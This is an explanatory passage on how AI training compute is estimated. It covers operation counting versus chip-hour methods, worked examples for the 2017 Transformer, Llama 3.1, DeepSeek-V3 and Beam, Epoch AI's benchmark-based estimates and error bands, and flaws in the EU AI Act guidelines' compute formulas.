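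Epoch prefers counting operations when it has the information, because the chip method usually requires a guess at utilisation. The guide recommends using both methods if possible. Where both were possible, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Counting can also be much more detailed than 6ND. For the 70-billion-parameter version of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, the developers wrote a short script that adds up all the major operations, and got 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

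### Four estimates of the 2017 Transformer

Epoch's main example of counting operations is the original transformer, a translation model that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). One half, the encoder, reads the source sentence, and the other half, the decoder, writes the translation. They trained the larger version, which has 213 million parameters, for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs, with about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens per step.

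| Estimate | How it was made | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | counting layer by layer | 6.97 × 10^18 |
| OpenAI | not explained | 7.7 × 10^18 |
| 6ND | parameters × tokens | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Vaswani and colleagues | chip-time | 2.3 × 10^19 |

Epoch's count is too low because of one wrong input. Attention runs in 16 parallel parts called heads, and Epoch enters 64 as the length of the vector that each head reads. Vaswani and colleagues define each head's weight matrices as d_model × d_k, which here is 1,024 × 64. A head reads the full vector of 1,024 numbers and reduces it to 64. For one attention block, Epoch calculates

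2 × 16 × (64 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) ≈ 2.6 million FLOP per token

and changing the first 64 to 1,024 raises this to 8.5 million. The model has 18 such blocks, so the forward pass goes from 3.1 × 10^8 to 4.2 × 10^8 FLOP per token and the total from 6.97 × 10^18 to 9.3 × 10^18. Epoch also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000. With the roughly 37,000 tokens that Vaswani and colleagues used for English and German, the total is 9.7 × 10^18, within about 1% of 6ND.

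Epoch AI's documentation repeats the example and checks it by calculating the number of parameters. The result, about 210 million, is close to the published 213 million only because two mistakes nearly cancel. The wrong vector length leaves out about 53 million weights from the attention blocks. The calculation also counts the vocabulary table three times, twice for the embeddings and once for the output layer, although Vaswani and colleagues used one shared table. Correcting both mistakes and using the larger vocabulary gives 214 million parameters.

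In 6ND, D for this model is 25,000 × 300,000 = 7.5 billion, because a source token goes through only the encoder and a target token through only the decoder, so it takes one of each to use all the weights once. Counting all 50,000 tokens in each step would wrongly double the estimate to 1.9 × 10^19, even though that is close to the 2.3 × 10^19 in the original paper.

Vaswani and colleagues got that last figure by multiplying eight GPUs by 3.5 days and by 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, their estimate of the P100's sustained speed. That estimate is close to the chip's peak, which NVIDIA puts at 9.3 or 10.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s depending on the version. Their estimate for an older chip, the K40, is also close to peak, at 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s compared with the 4.2 × 10^12 that OpenAI gives before allowing for utilisation. The corrected count of 9.3 × 10^18 implies that the P100s averaged about 3.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s.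 This is 41% of the assumed speed, a normal utilisation, which explains the whole gap between the two counts.

OpenAI gives a figure of 0.089 petaflop/s-days without showing its calculation. That is almost exactly a third of the published 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilisation, so it may have multiplied the published figure by that percentage.

### Both methods on newer models

Developers of several large models have published enough information to apply both methods. These models include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is dense, meaning every token uses all the weights, and two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 from 2024 and Beam from 2026.

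| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion | 501 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| 6ND, with active parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.66 million (H800) | 3.23 million (GB300) |
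| FLOP possible at BF16 peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 35% | 13% |
| Chip estimate at 30–50% | 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 | 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 | 7.8–13 × 10^24 |

For Llama, the two methods agree well. The chip-hours come from Meta's model card, as copied on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. The card also gives 39.3 million hours, the total for three models. Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% and more than 90% of the time spent on useful training, which together suggest an overall utilization of at least 34–39%, consistent with the 35% implied by the operation count and chip-hours. Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP matches 6ND, so it probably isn't a separate measurement. Attention would add at most about 7% to the 6ND count, since only about 800 billion tokens went into the long-context stage.

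DeepSeek-V3 shows why active parameters matter. Using all 671 billion parameters in 6ND gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct count and more than Llama's. The chip-hours show that this figure is too high. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.66 million hours for pretraining. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for these number formats. Even running continuously at their 8-bit peak, the chips would have produced only 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The same mistake with Beam inflates the count 21-fold, which is also more than its chips could have done.

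The number format causes a less obvious problem. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, DeepSeek-V3 was trained using 8-bit arithmetic. The operation count implies a utilisation of 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Someone who correctly chose the 8-bit peak and assumed the usual 30–50% utilisation would get 5.7–9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about two to three times the operation count.

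Beam is even harder to estimate with the chip method, although Reflection mostly used 16-bit numbers and published the number of chips and the length of the run. Assuming 30–50% utilization gives an estimate 2.3 to 3.9 times the one from counting operations. Reflection's report explains most of the difference. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to crashes, repeated work and 1.7 days when the cluster was running other jobs. After each of 103 restarts, the chips also took about half an hour to get back to 90% of their normal speed. Multiplying 77% by the average MFU of 18% gives about 14%, close to the 13% in the table. Someone with only the chip-hours could not have known any of this, whereas counting operations requires only two numbers from the report's abstract.

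## Estimates since 2024: undisclosed models, reinforcement learning and European rules

Counting operations requires the model's size and the number of training tokens, and estimating from hardware time requires the number of chip-hours. Many leading developers now publish none of these figures. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023 but had compute figures for only 44. Epoch estimates the compute of some of the others from their test scores.

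### Reading compute off benchmark scores

To estimate an undisclosed model's training compute, Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute and benchmark scores are both known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimates differ between benchmarks, so Epoch takes the median. It then combines this with whatever is known about the developer's chips or spending.

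In a mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimated by this method that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". That is consistent with the estimate, since 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $50 million on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, roughly the rental price in 2024.

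To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated them from the rest.

| Model left out | Known compute, FLOP | Estimate from benchmarks, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2. The method tends to overestimate training compute for models that learn more from each FLOP than the models used to fit the curve, which may be why its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 is 4.6 times too high. To limit this, Epoch fits the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

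These estimates can't be used to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are calculated from those scores. If a developer found a way to get the same scores with a third of the compute, the method would estimate three times the compute actually used and place the model on the old curve of scores against compute. The chart would not show the improvement, and the curve would look more reliable than it is. Epoch's database has a field for the estimation method so that researchers can filter these models out.

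The method also fails for reasoning models, because their scores reflect the extra computation they do while answering as well as their training. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's 2025 list have no training compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

### How wide the error bands are

Epoch labels each database record Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning that the true value should fall within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 of the recorded one, respectively, 90% of the time. An estimate that assumes a utilisation of 30–50% is still Confident if everything else is known. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, Speculative figures may be based on partial hardware details, benchmark scores or leaks.

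The table applies each band to Epoch's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

| Band | GPT-4, FLOP | Grok 4, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (3 times) | 7.0 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Likely (10 times) | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^27 |
| Speculative (31 times) | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 |

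Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, because the chips and training time come from second-hand reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a leak that put the run at about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. With 30–50% utilisation, that gives 1.8–3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a far narrower range than the Speculative band. Most of the remaining doubt is whether the leak is right. The label describes the least certain of a record's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure can be more certain than the label suggests.

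Epoch AI gives no uncertainty band with its headline figure for Grok 4. Even the widest of Epoch's three bands would keep the estimate above 10^25 FLOP, whereas GPT-4 could fall below that threshold under any of them.

As of September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. The main reason is probably that Epoch lacks the information to estimate newer models, since nearly all leading models now reason before answering and the benchmark method doesn't apply to them. Developers may also have avoided much larger single runs. According to Transformer, a run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice Grok 4's, would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, told the publication that this "would be pretty irresponsible".

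### What a developer's total capacity says about one run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the computing capacity that five developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
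| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed into a number of chips, using the mix that NVIDIA was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity for investors.

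Capacity measures how fast chips can compute, while training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. To estimate that total from capacity, an estimator has to know what share of the chips the run used and for how long, and Epoch's capacity figures include neither. They also combine training with research and with serving users. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs.

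The figures can still set a ceiling on training compute. At 40% of 16-bit peak, OpenAI's whole fleet could do about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run using a tenth of the fleet would roughly match Grok 4's training compute, and one using a hundredth would come to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The capacity estimate gives no reason to think either share more likely. For Grok 4 itself, the ceiling rules out the top of the Speculative band, 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, because SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would have needed about two years to do that much computation.

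### Reinforcement learning and discarded samples

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. 6ND undercounts this stage because the model has to write its own training data. For a model with N active parameters, each token of an answer takes

- 2N FLOP to generate, for one forward pass;
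- 2N if a reference model of the same size, usually a frozen earlier copy, also scores the answer to keep the model from drifting too far;
- 6N to train on, for a forward and a backward pass.

The total is 10N with a reference model and 8N without one. An estimator can also get 8N with a reference model by assuming that training reuses the forward pass the model ran to write the token. Training would then add only the 4N backward pass, for a total of 2N + 2N + 4N = 8N. In practice, the software that generates answers rarely keeps the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, so the chips usually repeat the forward pass, and 10N is closer to the work done.

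Discarding answers raises the compute per trained token further. Developers often drop all the sampled answers to a question if every one is right or every one is wrong, because there may be nothing to learn from comparing them. If only a fraction f of the generated tokens is used for training, generation takes 2N/f FLOP per trained token. Keeping one token in ten therefore takes 20N for generation, 2N for scoring by the reference model and 6N for training, or 28N in total. The total rises to 46N if the reference model also scores the discarded answers. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, training on 100 billion tokens would take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at 10N, with nothing discarded, and 1.0 × 10^23 at 28N. These are 1% and 3% of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

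If the grader is a language model, it adds to the total. Processing each answer takes another 2 FLOP per token for each of the grader's active parameters, and generating the verdict takes additional compute.

Estimating compute from chip-hours is also harder for post-training. *EngGPT2* reports 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP over about 4,000 A100-hours of fine-tuning and alignment, which is 8% of the chips' peak, compared with about 21% in pretraining. An outsider who assumed 30% would have overestimated the compute nearly fourfold.

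Epoch's main compute figure includes pretraining but not fine-tuning, which has its own column. DataHub's *API Access* page, which describes a March 2026 copy of the database, also lists separate fields for post-training and for generating synthetic data. Comparing an Epoch figure with a legal threshold may require adding those fields.

### The Commission's formulas

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate this compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

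The annex gives a hardware formula,

C = N × L × H × U

where N is here the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilisation. For some large, dense language models, it also gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

which is the 6ND rule with P for the number of parameters. Like Epoch, the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format.

Developers can use any method as long as they judge that its estimate differs from the true value by no more than 30% of the estimate. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore meet the standard even if the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. With any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the true value could be above the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines nevertheless ask for two significant figures in a notification.

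The Commission's compute estimates can depend heavily on the utilisation it assumes. It has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. One of the examples it gives to support this threshold is an image generator that took 200,000 A100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the result would be 6.5 × 10^22, which is below the threshold.

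For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Evaluations and safety testing that don't improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of existing weights that a developer merges or builds into the model | Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another |
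| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The same reasoning would cover discarded answers in reinforcement learning, though the annex doesn't name them. In distillation, a small model gains some of the abilities of a much larger one by learning from it, but the larger model's training doesn't count towards the total. The legal count is therefore much lower than the compute behind the small model.

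The annex seems unchanged so far. In May 2026 the European Commission's page for the guidelines still had only the July 2025 text. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the law is meant to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other rules. The firm dates the general-purpose guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint because it is exactly a year after the date of the known text.

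### A misplaced variable and an undefined count

The annex limits 6PD to "large" models. Under its footnote 13, a dense transformer is large if its number of parameters is far greater than its context length in tokens divided by 12. The test is meant to ensure that attention, which 6PD leaves out, is negligible. But Kaplan and colleagues' condition compares the context length with the model's width, not its number of parameters.

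The change makes the test meaningless, because every language model in use passes it. Even with a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is only 10,923, far fewer than the number of parameters in any such model. Under the original condition, a model of width 16,384 exceeds that threshold by a factor of only 1.5, and attention adds about 67% to the 6PD count. A developer who trained this model entirely at that context length could follow footnote 13 and still fall well outside the 30% margin. For this model, attention exceeds the margin at contexts above about 59,000 tokens. Few developers train for long at such lengths, so the mistake has probably done little harm, but replacing "number of parameters" with "width" would fix it.

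The Act's definition of a FLOP is loose too. Article 3(67) covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. This supports counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Taken literally, "assignment" would also include storing the result, which none of the usual methods count. The annex settles the count in practice, because the 6 in 6PD and the peak speeds on chip makers' datasheets both treat a multiply-accumulate as two operations.

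A developer whose software counts each multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two could still misjudge whether a model exceeds the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch puts NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but counting one operation would give 9 × 10^24. The opposite mistake, doubling a figure that already counts two, would raise Qwen2.5 72B from 7.9 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. Both errors exceed the 30% margin.

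### Does "GPU utilisation" mean speed or time?

The annex defines U only as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation". For the formula to work, U has to be the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, so that H × U gives their actual speed. It should also leave out recomputation, which the Commission excludes. But in NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, "GPU utilization" means the share of time that a chip is running any program, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can score close to 100%.

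Chen, Parker and colleagues may have run into this problem in *Thomson* (August 2026). They applied the hardware formula to a model they made by training Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B further. They measured utilisation while training a smaller model and used the same rates for the larger one: 85% for continued pretraining, 66% for preference training, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. The total came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the figure they would have got by assuming 30% throughout. The 32 chips that ran the grading models in each reinforcement-learning stage account for about 6% of the total.

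A rate of 85% would be extraordinary as a share of peak. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, and mixture-of-experts models like Qwen3.5 usually do worse. Chen and colleagues mention 6PD with active parameters as a cross-check, but their section on compute doesn't give the result. It is easy to work out for continued pretraining, where they describe a budget of 200 billion tokens and the model has 17 billion active parameters:

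6 × (17 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP

The hardware formula gave 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the same stage, about 12 times as much. If the final run used the full budget, the chips achieved about 7% of their peak. Even the 30% assumption would have been more than four times too high.

The 85% is most likely the share of time the chips were busy. This is a guess, because the paper's section on compute doesn't describe how the rates were measured, but it would explain both the high rate and the gap. The error wouldn't change the model's legal status, since running every chip at peak would have given only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. But a twelvefold overestimate for a model whose true compute was 2 × 10^24 FLOP would give 2.4 × 10^25 and trigger a notification.
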